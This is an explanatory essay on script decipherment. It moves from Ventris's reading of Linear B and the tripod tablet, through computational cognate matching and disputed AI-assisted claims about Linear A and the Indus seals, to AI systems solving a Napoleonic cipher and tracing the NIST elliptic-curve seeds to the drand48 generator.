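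### An unexpected language

Ventris had expected the language to be related to Etruscan, a language of ancient Italy. In 1940 he had written that the theory that it was Greek required "a deliberate disregard for historical plausibility". Most experts agreed. They thought the rulers of Knossos were a separate people, the Minoans, and that Greek speakers had at most been their subjects.

Many Greek words end in *s*, which the scribes of Linear B left out. Cypriot scribes wrote the final *s* with the sign *se*, so *se* is very common at the end of Cypriot words. Linear B has a similar sign, but because it rarely comes last, scholars inferred that the language could hardly be Greek.

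Evans had come close to the answer decades earlier. On one tablet, a two-sign word stood next to a small horse's head without a mane. With Cypriot sound values, the word reads *po-lo*, and the Greek for a foal is *pōlos*. He rejected the reading because he was convinced that Linear B could not be Greek.

Ventris now had sound values for many signs, and they kept giving Greek words. The masculine and feminine words for "total" read *to-so* and *to-sa*, from the Greek for "so much". The words for "boy" and "girl" read *ko-wo* and *ko-wa*, early forms of *kouros* and *korē*. These readings were good evidence because scholars had already worked out the words' meanings from pictures and sums, without relying on sound values. By June 1952 Ventris had changed his mind, and on 1 July he told BBC listeners that the tablets were written in an archaic Greek, 500 years older than Homer.

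Ventris's earlier belief that the language was related to Etruscan did surprisingly little harm, because he had built the grid from patterns that would look the same whatever the language was. Evans, by contrast, had rejected a correct reading because it conflicted with his own belief about the language.

### The tripod tablet

Scholars had good reason to be suspicious of another decipherment. Bedřich Hrozný, who had made his name by showing that Hittite belonged to the same family as Greek and Latin, published one in 1949. He compared Linear B signs with those of half a dozen other scripts and assumed a language akin to Hittite. He read one Pylos tablet as a record of a tribute of saffron capsules, whereas Chadwick translates it as a record of leases held by a priestess and others, with an amount of wheat. F. G. Gordon, who assumed that the language was like Basque, turned inventories into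 poems and read one tablet upside down. A solver with this much freedom can find a meaning in almost any text, because every free choice adds to the key and pushes the unicity distance beyond the length of the text.

Ventris had allowed himself far less freedom, but Bennett and others still worried that he had fitted his sound values to the tablets he was reading. Trying the values on a tablet he had not seen would test this. On 4 and 10 June 1952, a few days after Ventris circulated a note proposing that the language was Greek, the archaeologist Carl Blegen dug up the two halves of a tablet at Pylos. It was too dirty to read until the following year. Blegen then applied Ventris's values to it himself, and in May 1953 he sent Ventris a copy and asked whether coincidence could be ruled out.

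The tablet lists vessels, with a drawing next to each entry. One entry begins with *ti-ri-po-de*, which is *tripode*, Greek for "two tripods", and ends with a drawing of a three-legged cauldron and the number 2. The word next to a single cauldron is *ti-ri-po*. Further along, the words beside drawings of cups change with the number of handles: *qe-to-ro-we* for four, *ti-ri-jo-we* for three and *a-no-we* for none.

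If each sign were randomly assigned one of about 60 values, four particular signs would spell *ti-ri-po-de* about once in 13 million tries. That figure overstates the evidence, because other Greek words for a cauldron would also have counted as a success. Linear B spelling is also loose. One sign can stand for *ka*, *ga* or *kha*, and scribes left out many consonants, so a reader has some choice about which Greek word to see. The Edinburgh classicist Arthur Beattie argued in 1956 that the match was due to chance, given this flexibility. But even if a hundred different words had been acceptable, the odds against matching the first word alone by chance would be over 100,000 to one, and the matches with the handles would also have to be coincidences.

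Beattie later alleged that Ventris had seen the tablet before finishing the decipherment. Blegen replied that it had been locked away until late July and illegible for months after that. Most English-speaking scholars had accepted the decipherment by 1954, and almost everyone had by the 1980s.

### The outside knowledge Ventris needed

An *anchor* is outside knowledge that ties unknown symbols to known things. A translation is the most obvious kind. Ventris had no translation, but he had several other anchors.

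| Anchor | What it contributed | What would have failed without it |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures and numerals | The subject of the tablets, the words for "total", "boy" and "girl", and the distinction between male and female | The gender evidence for the grid, and the check on the tripod tablet |
| Knowledge of other writing systems | The conclusion that Linear B was a syllabary, and the test for plain vowels | The whole idea of signs that share a consonant or a vowel |
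| Knowledge of inflected languages | The explanation for changing word endings | Most of the grid |
| The Cypriot script | The guess that 30 was *ni* | One shortcut to Amnisos |
| Cretan place names, and where each tablet was found | The first reliable sounds | The step from the grid to pronunciation |
| The Greek language | The meaning of the words | Translation |

What helped most was that the tablets were in Greek, a language scholars already knew. Etruscan is written in a form of the Greek alphabet, so scholars can pronounce thousands of its inscriptions, but they have found no language close enough to explain most of the words. If the language of Linear B had been as unfamiliar, Ventris could still have used place names to read the tablets aloud and pick out the towns, but he would have understood little else beyond what the pictures showed.

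The place names had survived because Greeks of later centuries kept using them, so they gave Ventris something like a tiny bilingual text. More tablets could have helped him perfect the grid, but without the names its rows would still have had no sounds attached.

Ventris could probably have done without the Cypriot script, because the relations within the grid pointed to Amnisos and Knossos anyway. Most of the resemblances that scholars saw between Cypriot and Linear B were misleading. One expert equated 32 signs with Cypriot ones, and only 11 of these matches were right or nearly right. Still, scholars had deciphered Cypriot in the 1870s with the help of inscriptions in two languages, so the value *ni*, which Ventris took from Cypriot, came indirectly from a bilingual text.

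### Programs that match related words

Computer scientists later automated one part of this work, matching words in a lost language to words in a known relative. Two words are *cognates* if they descend from the same ancestor, as English *foal* and Greek *pōlos* do. Luo, Cao and Barzilay reported the first automatic results for Linear B in *Neural Decipherment via Minimum-Cost Flow* (2019).

Their program takes a list of words in the lost script and a list in the known language, without being told which belong together. It has to learn two things that depend on each other. If it knew how the signs corresponded to letters, it could pair up the words, and if it knew the pairs, it could work out the signs. So it starts with a poor guess and improves it in rounds:

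1. It gives every possible pair of words the same small weight.
2. It trains a neural network on these weighted pairs to turn a word in the lost script into its counterpart, one character at a time.
3. For each pair, it works out the cost of the match, which is the number of letters it would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the network's output into the known word.
4. It chooses the cheapest set of pairs for the whole vocabulary.
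5. It blends the new pairs with those from earlier rounds, resets the network and goes back to the second step.

The fourth step is the "minimum-cost flow" of the title. It works like a network of pipes that run from a source to each lost word, from there to each known word, and on to a drain. Each pipe can carry only one unit, so no word can have two partners. This prevents the program from matching one convenient Greek word to everything. Each pipe between two words has a cost, set by how that match scores, and the program has to send a fixed number of units through the network at the lowest total cost.

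Luo and colleagues tested their program on 919 Linear B words written with 70 different signs. In the easier test, the program received the 919 matching Greek words and paired 84.7% correctly. In the harder test, it received only 455 Greek names of places, gods and people, so about half the Linear B words had no match. It correctly paired 67.3% of the words that had a match, while random guessing would pair well under 1%.

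The program was also tested on Ugaritic, an ancient Semitic language of Syria, with 7,353 Ugaritic words, 41,263 Hebrew words and 2,214 cognates to find. It identified 65.9% of the cognates correctly. The previous best result was 60.4%, from a program that had also been given information about how Hebrew words are built.

The Linear B result is impressive, but the program started from a much better position than Ventris. It received Greek vocabulary, so it did not have to work out which language the tablets were written in, a problem that had defeated scholars for fifty years. Its word lists came from a modern dictionary of Linear B, with uncertain translations removed, and every Greek name on the list had a match, whereas Ventris had to guess which towns the tablets mentioned. However, the program used no pictures, no grid, and no information about where the tablets had been found.

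The 2019 program also relied on assumptions about how languages change, including that related words keep their letters in roughly the same order. When Luo and colleagues removed the penalty that enforced this order, accuracy on Ugaritic fell from 65.9% to zero. Removing a direct link between corresponding characters had the same effect, and without the flow step accuracy was 8.6%. Yannis Assael, a computer scientist who helped build a program that restores damaged Greek inscriptions, told the Long Now Foundation that decipherment is a matching problem with too little data for networks that learn mostly from examples. The 2019 program's assumptions helped make up for that shortage.

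*Deciphering Undersegmented Ancient Scripts Using Phonetic Prior* (Luo, Hartmann and colleagues, 2020) dealt with two harder conditions: texts without spaces between words, and languages whose closest relative is unknown. Its program looks for stretches of text that could be words of the known language and leaves the rest unmatched. It represents each known sound by features such as where in the mouth a speaker makes it, so it rates a change from *b* to *p* as more likely than a change from *b* to a very different sound. This version handles only alphabetic scripts, so it could not be used on Linear B without changes.

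The main test used Gothic text with the spaces removed. Gothic is a Germanic language that scholars can read. The program tried to match it to Old Norse, Old English and Proto-Germanic, the reconstructed ancestor of the whole family and the closest of the three to Gothic. The table shows how often the right answer was among the program's ten best guesses.

| Known language | No Gothic letters known | Seven letters known | All letters known |
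|---|---|---|---|
| Proto-Germanic | 82% | 75% | 86% |
| Old Norse | 21% | 40% | 60% |
| Old English | 5% | 20% | 50% |

Every row uses the same text and program. With no letters known, changing the related language lowered the score from 82% to 5%. Knowing how the letters sounded made up for much of the difference, but the program still did far better with a close relative than with a distant one. Restoring three quarters of the spaces between words raised the score for Old English with no letters known from 5% to 25%. On Ugaritic, with all word breaks in place, the new program scored 77.8%, compared with 65.9% for the earlier one.

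To identify a related language, the program compares candidates by how much of the text it can match to each and the confidence level of those matches. It correctly matched Gothic with the Germanic languages and Ugaritic with Hebrew. Luo and colleagues then applied it to Iberian, a language of pre-Roman Spain that scholars can largely pronounce but not understand. No candidate stood out clearly. Basque, the traditional favourite, did slightly better than the others, perhaps because its sounds are similar to those of Iberian, but the researchers did not consider this strong evidence that the two languages are related.

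The program did have some success with Iberian personal names that Roman writers had recorded in Latin. The right match was among its top ten candidates 60% of the time, or 75% when it was given the sounds of the letters. Like the Cretan town names Ventris used, these names had survived in another language. Recognising them does not reveal what other Iberian words mean. For that, the program would need a related language, and nobody has found one yet.

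## Why Linear A and the Indus script remain unread

The Minoans wrote Linear A on Crete from about 1800 to 1450 BC, and the scribes of Linear B later took most of their signs from it. As with Iberian, scholars can pronounce much of it but understand almost none. The Indus script comes from cities that flourished over 4,000 years ago in what is now Pakistan and northwest India. Nobody knows how to pronounce it, and some researchers doubt that it is writing at all. In 2026 two amateurs, both working with Anthropic's AI model Claude, announced that they had deciphered one script each.

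According to *Silent letters from the past* in Times Higher Education, Ventris thought that deciphering a script without a bilingual text or proper names required enough material to analyse and a language related to a known one. Linear A has too little material, and its language has no agreed relative. There is more Indus text, but nearly all of it is in inscriptions of about five signs.

### What scholars know about Linear A

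Wikipedia's *Linear A* reports 1,427 inscribed objects with about 7,400 signs in total, which would fit on two sheets of paper. The objects average about five signs each. The longest known inscription has 119, according to Language Hat's *Longest Known Linear A Inscription*.

About 60 Linear A signs have counterparts in Linear B, and scholars assume that they sounded alike. Some evidence supports this, such as the word *pa-i-to* in the Linear A tablets, which is how Linear B scribes spelled Phaistos. The signs that occur only in Linear A have no agreed sounds. According to *Minoan Inscriptions on Libation Vessels*, only one of them, number 301, definitely stands for a syllable.

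Scholars can also establish a few meanings without knowing the language. Many of the tablets are accounts, and *Minoan Tablets from Hagia Triada* describes lists that end with the word *ku-ro* and a number. Wherever the entries survive in full, the number is their sum, so *ku-ro* means "total". On one tablet, for example, five words that are probably men's names each have a 1 beside them, and the next line reads *ku-ro* 5. Woods and Jemelka use Claude Code and ChatGPT as research assistants in a long-running attempt to read Linear A. They report only results that pass checks against the tablets, such as the arithmetic, the structure of the accounts and some candidate names.

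Knowing what a word means is not enough to identify its language. The American scholar Cyrus Gordon thought Linear A was Semitic, and *ku-ro* resembles the Hebrew *kol*, "all", if the signs for *r* also covered *l*, as they did in Linear B. But the script distinguishes only about 12 consonants, so two consonants will match a given pair by chance about once in 144 tries. With five words for "all", "sum" or "whole" from each of 20 languages, the chance of at least one match among the hundred words is about even.

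The other large source of evidence is the *libation formula*, a series of words that recurs, with variations, on stone vessels from mountain sanctuaries. Thomas (2022), in *Reflections on Morphology in the Language of the Linear A Libation Formula*, interprets these texts as dedications to one or more deities. They contain no sums, so there is much less to check a translation against. In 1958, Leonard Palmer linked Linear A to Luwian, an ancient language of what is now Turkey. Gordon argued for West Semitic. Thomas adds that the script may have recorded more than one language. The book *Documents in Minoan Luwian Semitic and Pelasgian* (2016) finds three in the Minoan texts.

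### Barber's threshold

Elizabeth Barber's *Archaeological Decipherment* (1974) gives a mathematical method for estimating how much text a provable decipherment requires. The amount depends on the kind of script and on what is already known about the language. In Language Log's *Decipherment of Linear A* (2023), Barber concludes that there is still too little Linear A text if its language is unrelated to any known one, and barely enough if scholars know a related language.

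The threshold resembles Shannon's unicity distance, and a similar calculation shows why a language unrelated to any known one raises it. If a syllabary has 90 signs and the solver knows the language, matching the signs to 90 known syllables takes about 460 bits. At two or three bits per sign of text, about 200 signs should be enough. A real decipherment needs much more text, because the spelling is rough, many of the words are names, and the known language is usually only related to the one in the inscriptions. If the language is unknown, its vocabulary becomes part of the key. Picking one meaning out of a thousand takes ten bits, so 500 words add 5,000 bits. The inscriptions can supply those bits only where something outside the language limits what a word could mean, as the sums do for *ku-ro*. A word that occurs twice on broken vessels may never have enough context, even if every sign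 in it is legible.

Barber thinks deciphering a Semitic language would also take more text than survives. Semitic roots consist mainly of consonants, and the vowels between them change with the grammar. In Arabic, *kataba* means "he wrote" and *kutiba* means "it was written". A syllabary would spell these *ka-ta-ba* and *ku-ti-ba*, which share only their last sign. A scholar looking for stable stems, as Kober did, would have trouble seeing that they are forms of the same verb.

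Barber says that nobody can prove or disprove a decipherment below the threshold amount of text. This is true of most readings of the Phaistos disc, a single clay disc from Crete with 45 different signs. One such reading treats it as a double hymn to Zeus and the Minotaur. But as a general rule the claim is slightly too strong, since a translation in which *ku-ro* means "sheep" is wrong however little text there is.

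A script can also remain unread when enough text survives. Rongorongo, the script of Easter Island, survives in about 12,000 characters, some in long inscriptions, and its language is related to one islanders still speak. The computational linguist Richard Sproat told the Long Now Foundation that it was "kind of a decipherer's dream", but nobody has come close to a convincing reading.

### How short texts fit many languages

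In an invented corpus of four inscriptions written with three signs, a solver may give each sign any syllable, as long as the sign keeps that value throughout.

| Inscription | Spanish (1 = *ca*, 2 = *sa*, 3 = *la*) | Japanese (1 = *ka*, 2 = *wa*, 3 = *shi*) | Hawaiian (1 = *ma*, 2 = *ka*, 3 = *la*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-2 | *casa*, house | *kawa*, river | *maka*, eye |
| 2-3 | *sala*, living room | *washi*, eagle | *kala*, surgeonfish |
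| 1-3 | *cala*, cove | *kashi*, oak | *māla*, garden |
| 3-1 | *laca*, lacquer | *shika*, deer | *lama*, torch |

All three solutions are consistent, and each reads the whole corpus. (The Hawaiian one ignores a long vowel, the kind of small liberty that decipherers often take.)

This is less of a coincidence than it looks. With 60 syllables to choose from, there are 60 × 59 × 58 = 205,320 ways to assign different values to three signs. If one in six two-syllable combinations happens to be a word, the expected number of assignments that make words of all four inscriptions is 205,320 / 6^4, or about 158 for each language. Three more inscriptions in the same three signs would bring this below one. But if a fifth inscription introduces a new sign, that sign can take any of the 57 remaining syllables, and one in six of these makes a word, so the number of false solutions rises to about 1,500.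 Rare signs therefore make it easier to find a false reading that fits a theory.

Decipherers have even more freedom in assigning meanings. The inscription from the Iouktas sanctuary in Crete includes the words *si-ru-te* and *ja-di-ki-tu*. The paper *Are the Minoan Linear A PK Za 4–18 libation invocations* matches *sirute* with a Luwian word for a praise offering, and a word *kitu* with the Luwian word for a priest. Issendai's *Minoan Personal Names from Dedicatory Inscriptions* takes the whole of *ja-di-ki-tu* to be a personal name, and either reading makes sense on a religious vessel.

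### Di Mino's Semitic reading

Tom Di Mino, a self-taught AI engineer and amateur linguist in New York's Hudson Valley, thinks that Linear A records an extinct Semitic language and that the Iouktas text is a prayer to a goddess. AI Clambake's *AI Engineer Claims to Have Cracked Linear A* (2026), written by an acquaintance of Di Mino, sets out the argument. The Iouktas text begins with the word *a-ta-i-301-wa-ja*, variants of which occur at five sanctuaries. Five of the word's six signs have Linear B sound values. On 22 May 2026 Di Mino gave the other, sign 301, the value *na*. He connected the resulting sequence, *na-wa-ja*, with the Semitic root N-W-Y, "to dwell".

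From there Di Mino proposed values for 40 signs, including 13 that previously had none, and compiled a lexicon of 408 words. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, built software for searching and cross-referencing the digitised inscriptions. Claude Code did not come up with the central idea, as a doctoral student in computing stresses in an article on Stuff.

The idea that Linear A records a Semitic language is respectable. Gordon published it in 1957, and *Linear A libation tables* (Eu Min, Perono Cacciafoco and Cavallaro, 2020) also explored it. The weak point in Di Mino's reading is sign 301. Di Mino could choose its sound value, and so needed only a Semitic root that ends in W-Y and suits a prayer. Hebrew has several, including R-W-Y (to drink one's fill), Q-W-Y (to hope) and Ṣ-W-Y (to command). On a vessel for pouring drink offerings, "drink one's fill" would arguably fit better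 than Di Mino's "dwell". The script also has another sign for *na*, which appears in three other words of the same inscription. Two signs can share a syllable or stand for slightly different sounds, but a decipherment ought to explain why they do.

The number of translated words is also weak evidence, because a wrong set of values can yield hundreds of them. In *Amateur may have cracked Linear A, a 120-year-old puzzle*, a discussion on the forum Hacker News, Kosturdistan cited more than 300 translated words as validation. Stuff's article warns that with so small a corpus "almost any hypothesis can find scattered matches".

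Linear B offers a better test. Judson explains in *The Undeciphered Signs of Linear B* that nearly one-sixth of its signs still have uncertain or unknown values, and Di Mino claims to have solved five of them. Since Linear B records Greek, the new values should, if they are correct, turn unreadable words into plausible Greek words or names. These signs are rare, so the evidence may be thin, but the proposal could still fail the test.

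In June, linguists at Rutgers and Cambridge were reviewing the claim, and Di Mino had a nine-page draft. Neither group appears to have published its conclusions since, so Linear A remains undeciphered.

### Raj's Tamil reading of the Indus seals

Archaeologists have found about 4,000 Indus inscriptions, many of them on small stone seals below a picture of an animal. On 24 November 2026 Siva Raj, an independent data scientist, announced a preprint that claims to read nearly two-thirds of them. Raj had asked Claude to decipher the script, and Claude had answered that this was impossible without a Rosetta Stone. Raj then asked how Linear B had been done and set out to copy the method. National Geographic's *Can AI Crack the Code to the Indus Script?* (2026) describes the procedure:

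1. Raj assumed that most signs stand for whole words, and that many seals carry names and titles.
2. The preprint divides each seal into an opener, a middle, a count and a closer.
3. Claude judged what each sign depicts, such as a fish.
4. It translated these words into Old Tamil, Sanskrit and Munda, a group of languages spoken mainly in eastern India.
5. It assessed which language has proper names that best fit the seals.
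6. As a control, it repeated the comparison with the signs scrambled.

According to Raj, Tamil fitted best. The preprint claims to have deciphered 150 signs, which account for 86% of the legible signs in the inscriptions.

The 86% measures how common the 150 signs are, so any other list of meanings for the same signs, right or wrong, would cover the same share. The scrambled control doesn't address the main doubt either. The method looks for names in a fixed layout, which scrambling destroys, so scrambled seals would probably do worse in any language. A failure on scrambled seals would show that the order of the signs matters, but not that the words are Tamil.

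Harsha Garlapati, an information architect, tried a control that changes the language instead. Garlapati ran Japanese through the same code, found that the same seal could be "read" in Japanese, and concluded that "the Indus script has not been cracked". Garlapati suspected that somebody could game the system by choosing "picture-friendly" names. Japanese has plenty of these, such as the surnames Yamada ("mountain field") and Ishikawa ("stone river"). If a language scores well because its names are easy to draw, its score is little evidence of who carved the seals.

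The Japanese test seriously weakens Raj's case but does not by itself rule out Tamil. That depends on how well each language fitted the whole corpus. If Tamil names fitted hundreds of seals that Japanese names did not, after equal effort on both, the difference would still need explaining. A member of the Dravidian family, which includes Tamil, has long been a leading candidate for the language of the Indus script.

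*A cryptanalytic decipherment of the Indus script* (yajnadevam, 2024) treats the inscriptions as one large cryptogram of the kind Shannon described and reads them as grammatical Sanskrit. In this solution the signs stand for consonants and vowels, whereas in Raj's most of them stand for whole words. At least one of the two must be wrong about both the language and the type of script.

The Indus script may remain unread because its signs don't record a language. Steve Farmer, Richard Sproat and Michael Witzel have argued that they were symbols more like coats of arms. Scholars who believe the Indus civilization had a literature suppose that its longer texts were written on materials that rotted. The three reply that other societies that wrote at length on such materials also left long inscriptions on pottery, stone or walls, and often writing tools. *Indus Signs as Merchant Marks* (2025) proposes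 that the signs had a commercial use, noting that the inscriptions occur on portable objects found with weights and seals.

Rajesh Rao, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, and colleagues tried to settle this statistically in 2009. They measured *conditional entropy*, the uncertainty that remains about the next sign once you know the present one:

H(Y|X) = −Σ p(x,y) log p(y|x)

Here p(x,y) is how often sign x comes directly before sign y, and p(y|x) is the chance of y once x has appeared. The result would be zero if every sign had only one possible successor, and highest if every sign were equally likely to follow any other. The Indus signs fell in between, close to real languages. Sproat objected to the comparison in *Ancient Symbols and Computational Linguistics* because Rao's main examples of non-linguistic symbols were artificial sets at the two extremes, one almost random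 and one rigidly ordered. An intermediate score rules out those extremes, but a system of emblems with loose rules about order could have one too.

### What would count as a fair test

The Past's *Lost languages* suggests judging a decipherment by whether it produces consistent readings. Consistency is necessary, but all three solutions to the invented corpus above are consistent. The tripod tablet was a much stronger test of the Linear B decipherment, because Ventris had chosen the sound values before anyone could read the tablet.

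A similar test is possible for Linear A. Someone who claims to have deciphered it could publish a complete list of sign values and word meanings, and someone else could apply the list to texts that weren't used to make it. The 119-sign inscription would be a good test of a list based only on older editions. New account tablets would be even better, because a word translated as "wheat" should appear beside the sign for wheat, not the sign for wine.

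A Semitic reading should also show regular sound changes. Where Latin has *ct*, Italian has *tt*, so *nocte*, *octo* and *lacte* become *notte*, *otto* and *latte*. A commenter on Lemmy, a discussion forum, refused to believe Di Mino without such rules linking Linear A to Hebrew. The demand is reasonable because a rule worked out from some words can be tested on others, which isn't possible with resemblances found one word at a time.

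The method needs testing on a script that scholars can already read. *Investigations into the Language(s) Behind Cretan Hieroglyphic and Linear A* does this by repeating its analysis of one Cretan script on a comparable sample of the Cypriot script. Miguel Valério, who studies the undeciphered Cypro-Minoan script, also used the Cypriot script to test a neural network that sorts variant signs, and it was right about 70% of the time. Raj could shorten the texts on readable ancient seals to five signs each and check whether the procedure picks the correct language from a list that includes Japanese.

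The fairest test on the Indus seals would set the sign values using half of the inscriptions and try them on the rest, with an equally determined solver working on each candidate language. Even then, there would be few ways to show that a reading of a five-sign seal is wrong. The seal has no sums, and its picture rarely helps to check the words because the same one-horned animal appears on a large share of the seals.

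Finding a name already known from another script would help more than a better search. For decades, scholars had only about 40 inscriptions in Linear Elamite, a script from ancient Iran, and could not read it, according to National Geographic's *Decoding the lost scripts of the ancient world*. The archaeologist François Desset made progress by finding in it the names of kings already known from cuneiform texts. Indus merchants traded with Mesopotamia, where scribes wrote in cuneiform, so an inscription that gives the same name in Indus script and cuneiform could still turn up.

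## A Napoleonic cipher and the origin of the elliptic-curve seeds

Two puzzles that AI models solved in autumn 2026 are the opposite of the Indus seals. The solver had only a page of coded text in one case and a handful of 20-byte numbers in the other, but that was enough to determine the answer, and anyone who found it could quickly confirm it.

### The letter to Marshal Marmont

In 1809 Napoleon had his stepson Eugène, the viceroy of Italy, send a coded letter to Marshal Auguste de Marmont. Marmont was on the eastern shore of the Adriatic, far from any other French troops. The letter's two dozen lines of symbols, numbers and letters gave the positions of the French and allied forces.

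Live Science's *'A kind of Rosetta Stone'* reports that Carter Church, an AI engineer at the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne, gave OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra one prompt and one image of the letter. The model produced a solution in six hours, and Church announced it on 30 September 2026. The image was a blurry scan from a 1969 French Army journal, according to The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026). The model therefore had to both transcribe the signs and break the code, tasks that different specialists usually do.

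Church chose the problem and did some of the checking. Kitson (2026), in *'Mixed feelings' as AI cracks centuries-old ciphers*, reports that Church needed to learn "very little" about codebreaking or the period. Church spent some evenings going over the result and then asked Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, to verify it. The letter had sat in an online academic archive and was not a problem that generations of experts had tried and failed to solve. Church said that "what AI mostly brings is persistence" and thinks historians neglect such ciphers because the traditional methods work but take weeks.

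A rough calculation suggests that the letter was long enough. Military ciphers of the time often had many more signs than the alphabet has letters, so a clerk could write a common letter in several ways. Suppose this one had 100 signs, each standing for any of 26 letters. Identifying the key would then take 100 × 4.7 = 470 bits. If French is about as redundant as English, at 3.2 bits per letter, the unicity distance is about 150 signs.

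Errors in reading the scan would raise that figure. For comparison, Kitson reports that a system trained on the medieval archives of Notre-Dame recognises 88% to 94% of characters. If one sign in ten were wrong, the errors would cancel about a third of the redundancy, and the solver would need roughly 230 signs. Two dozen lines of 30 signs each would contain 720.

Church told Live Science that there was "essentially zero chance" of a wrong key producing coherent and historically consistent text. The calculation supports this, as long as there is a key. Fluent French alone doesn't prove that there is one, because a language model can write a convincing letter from Eugène to Marmont without breaking any code. The evidence for a key is that one fixed table of values, applied sign by sign, turns the cipher into the French text, and a person can check this by hand.

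Even so, the letter could make sense as a whole and still have some details wrong. If a sign occurs only once or twice, giving it the wrong value would leave most of the text readable, especially if the sign stands for a whole word or name. Historians can check some of the names against other records of the 1809 campaign.

### Other ciphers solved in 2026

People using AI have cracked most of the ciphers on Tomokiyo's list since mid-September, Tomokiyo said in AFP's *'Mixed feelings'* (2026), the story that Kitson's article carries. Some codebreakers used Anthropic's models instead of OpenAI's. Tomokiyo wrote that 2026 would be remembered as a "turning point" for the field, but had "mixed feelings" because AI seemed to solve the problems so easily. A fellow codebreaker told Tomokiyo, "I feel useless." Tomokiyo expects some of the remaining ciphers to stay unsolved for years because there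 is less data to help solve them.

Not every announced solution is well established. Netzwoche's *Von Nazi-Spionen bis zum Zodiac-Killer* (2026), a Swiss survey of the recent solutions, raises the question of how reliable they are. Schneier's *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had solved a 370-year-old cipher in 44 minutes. The cipher is a two-line string of numbers associated with *Logopandecteision*, a 1653 book by the Scottish writer Thomas Urquhart. One reader replied with a link to a purported refutation, and another quoted an unsourced Wikipedia passage that disputed the cipher's position in the original book.

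Two lines of verse have perhaps 80 letters, which is more than enough text to solve a simple substitution cipher but not enough to solve one with a hundred signs. A solution to such a short text is convincing only if the solver had little freedom in choosing the key.

Schneier, a security expert, thinks the result fits a wider pattern in which AI is good at problems that involve "lots of searching and testing". The second puzzle is a clearer example, because testing an answer to it requires no judgement.

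### Unexplained numbers in an American standard

Elliptic-curve cryptography protects many web connections and digital signatures. The curves in question have the form

y² = x³ − 3x + b (mod p),

where "mod p" means keeping only the remainder after division by a large prime number p. Computers can easily combine points on such a curve, but nobody knows a practical way to reverse the process for a typical large curve. A few values of b might produce a weak curve, so users want to know that whoever picked b did not choose a weak one on purpose.

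A *seed* is meant to reassure the curve's users. It is an arbitrary 160-bit number that the designer puts through a hash function, a procedure that scrambles its input so that nobody can steer the output, and the result determines the curve's coefficient b. The designer can't work backwards from a weak curve to a seed, but could still try many seeds and keep one that gives a weak curve, so the protection depends on where the seed came from.

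The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted a set of these curves in 2000. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explanation. The seed for P-256, one of the curves, begins C49D3608 and looks random. People had some reason to be suspicious, because the NSA put a backdoor in another standard, a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG (Cook, *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, 2026).

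In 2014 the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein asked Jerry Solinas of the NSA about the seeds. Solinas remembered hashing a humorous English message, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", but not the exact words or procedure. Bob Reiter, the colleague who wrote the code, had also forgotten the details. Solinas died in early 2023. That October the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda offered a reward for the missing phrases. In *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*, he called the problem "an historical password cracking challenge".

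The theory was hard to disprove because each failed search ruled out only a small part of it. A phrase of 26 characters, at 1.5 bits each, takes about 39 bits to specify, so a computer could try a large share of the likely phrases of that length. But if none of them worked, the real phrase might have been longer, or Reiter's program might have added a counter in an unexpected format.

### The generator and the clock

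*Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that in October 2026 an Anthropic employee asked an internal research version of Claude where the seeds came from, without mentioning the phrase theory. Claude found in under 30 minutes that they came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator in the C standard library.

The generator holds a 48-bit number X, its *state*, and replaces it at each step by

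(25,214,903,917 × X + 11) mod 2^48.

A programmer starts the generator by supplying a number t, which sets the first state to 65,536 × t + 13,070. The NSA's program set t to the computer's clock time, in seconds since the start of 1970. It then drew one byte at a time, took each run of 20 bytes as a candidate seed, and rejected those that didn't give a valid curve.

Owen (2026), in *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means*, describes how Claude got there:

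1. Claude guessed that the NSA's software had used a random number generator from a 1990s C library. It wrote a program to test whether parts of each seed looked like consecutive outputs of one.
2. It noticed that in some seeds every 32-bit block began with a zero, which would happen by chance about once in 5,810 tries. A related function, lrand48, returns only 31 bits of the state, which would explain the zeros.
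3. The seeds of the five main NIST curves kept fewer bits from each step, so Claude could not read off the state directly. It recovered the state with lattice reduction, a standard technique for finding whole numbers that fit many approximate equations at once.
4. It ran the generator backwards until it reached a state that a clock reading could have produced.

The clue in the second step was weak. It gave about 12 bits of evidence, and a program that looks for many patterns will sometimes find one that strong by chance. The clue only had to suggest what to try next, because the later steps would expose a false lead. Six bytes of output are in principle enough to determine a 48-bit state, and each seed has 20 bytes, so the other 14 act as a check.

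*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) gives the clock reading for each curve and the position of its seed in the sequence of candidates.

| Curve | Clock reading (UTC) | Candidate number | Usable candidates skipped earlier in the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-192 | 18 May 1997, 14:45:34 | 139 | 0 |
| P-521 | 8 August 1997, 01:12:04 | 1,136 | 0 |
| P-256 | 16 August 1997, 01:52:34 | 1,842 | 1 |
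| P-384 | 30 August 1997, 14:50:08 | 2,688 | 0 |
| P-224 | 3 April 1998, 12:52:07 | 7,026 | 3 |

Valsorda wrote a separate version of the program in another language, confirmed the result and paid the reward, which the Anthropic team gave to charity. Anthropic also published short programs that regenerate the seeds, so anyone can check the result without trusting the company or its model.

### The odds of a false match

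Two years contain about 63 million seconds. P-224 needed 7,026 candidates, so allow 8,192 for each second. That makes about 5 × 10^11, or 2^39, seeds that the generator could have produced in 1997 and 1998. There are 2^160 possible seeds in all, so the chance that an unrelated seed would match one of the 2^39 is

2^39 / 2^160 = 2^-121,

or about one in 3 × 10^36. Claude was also free to choose among generators and ways of cutting their output into bytes. But even with a trillion such recipes to choose from, the chance of a false match would be only about 2^-81. The same recipe also reproduces five more seeds from a related banking standard, making ten in all.

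Four seeds for a different family of curves decode to February 1984, which is too early because nobody had yet proposed elliptic-curve cryptography. Doubling the clock readings gives 17 April 1998, so Anthropic suggests that the program halved the time. This extra assumption was made to fit the data, but it reduces the margin of more than a hundred bits by only a few, so the match is still strong.

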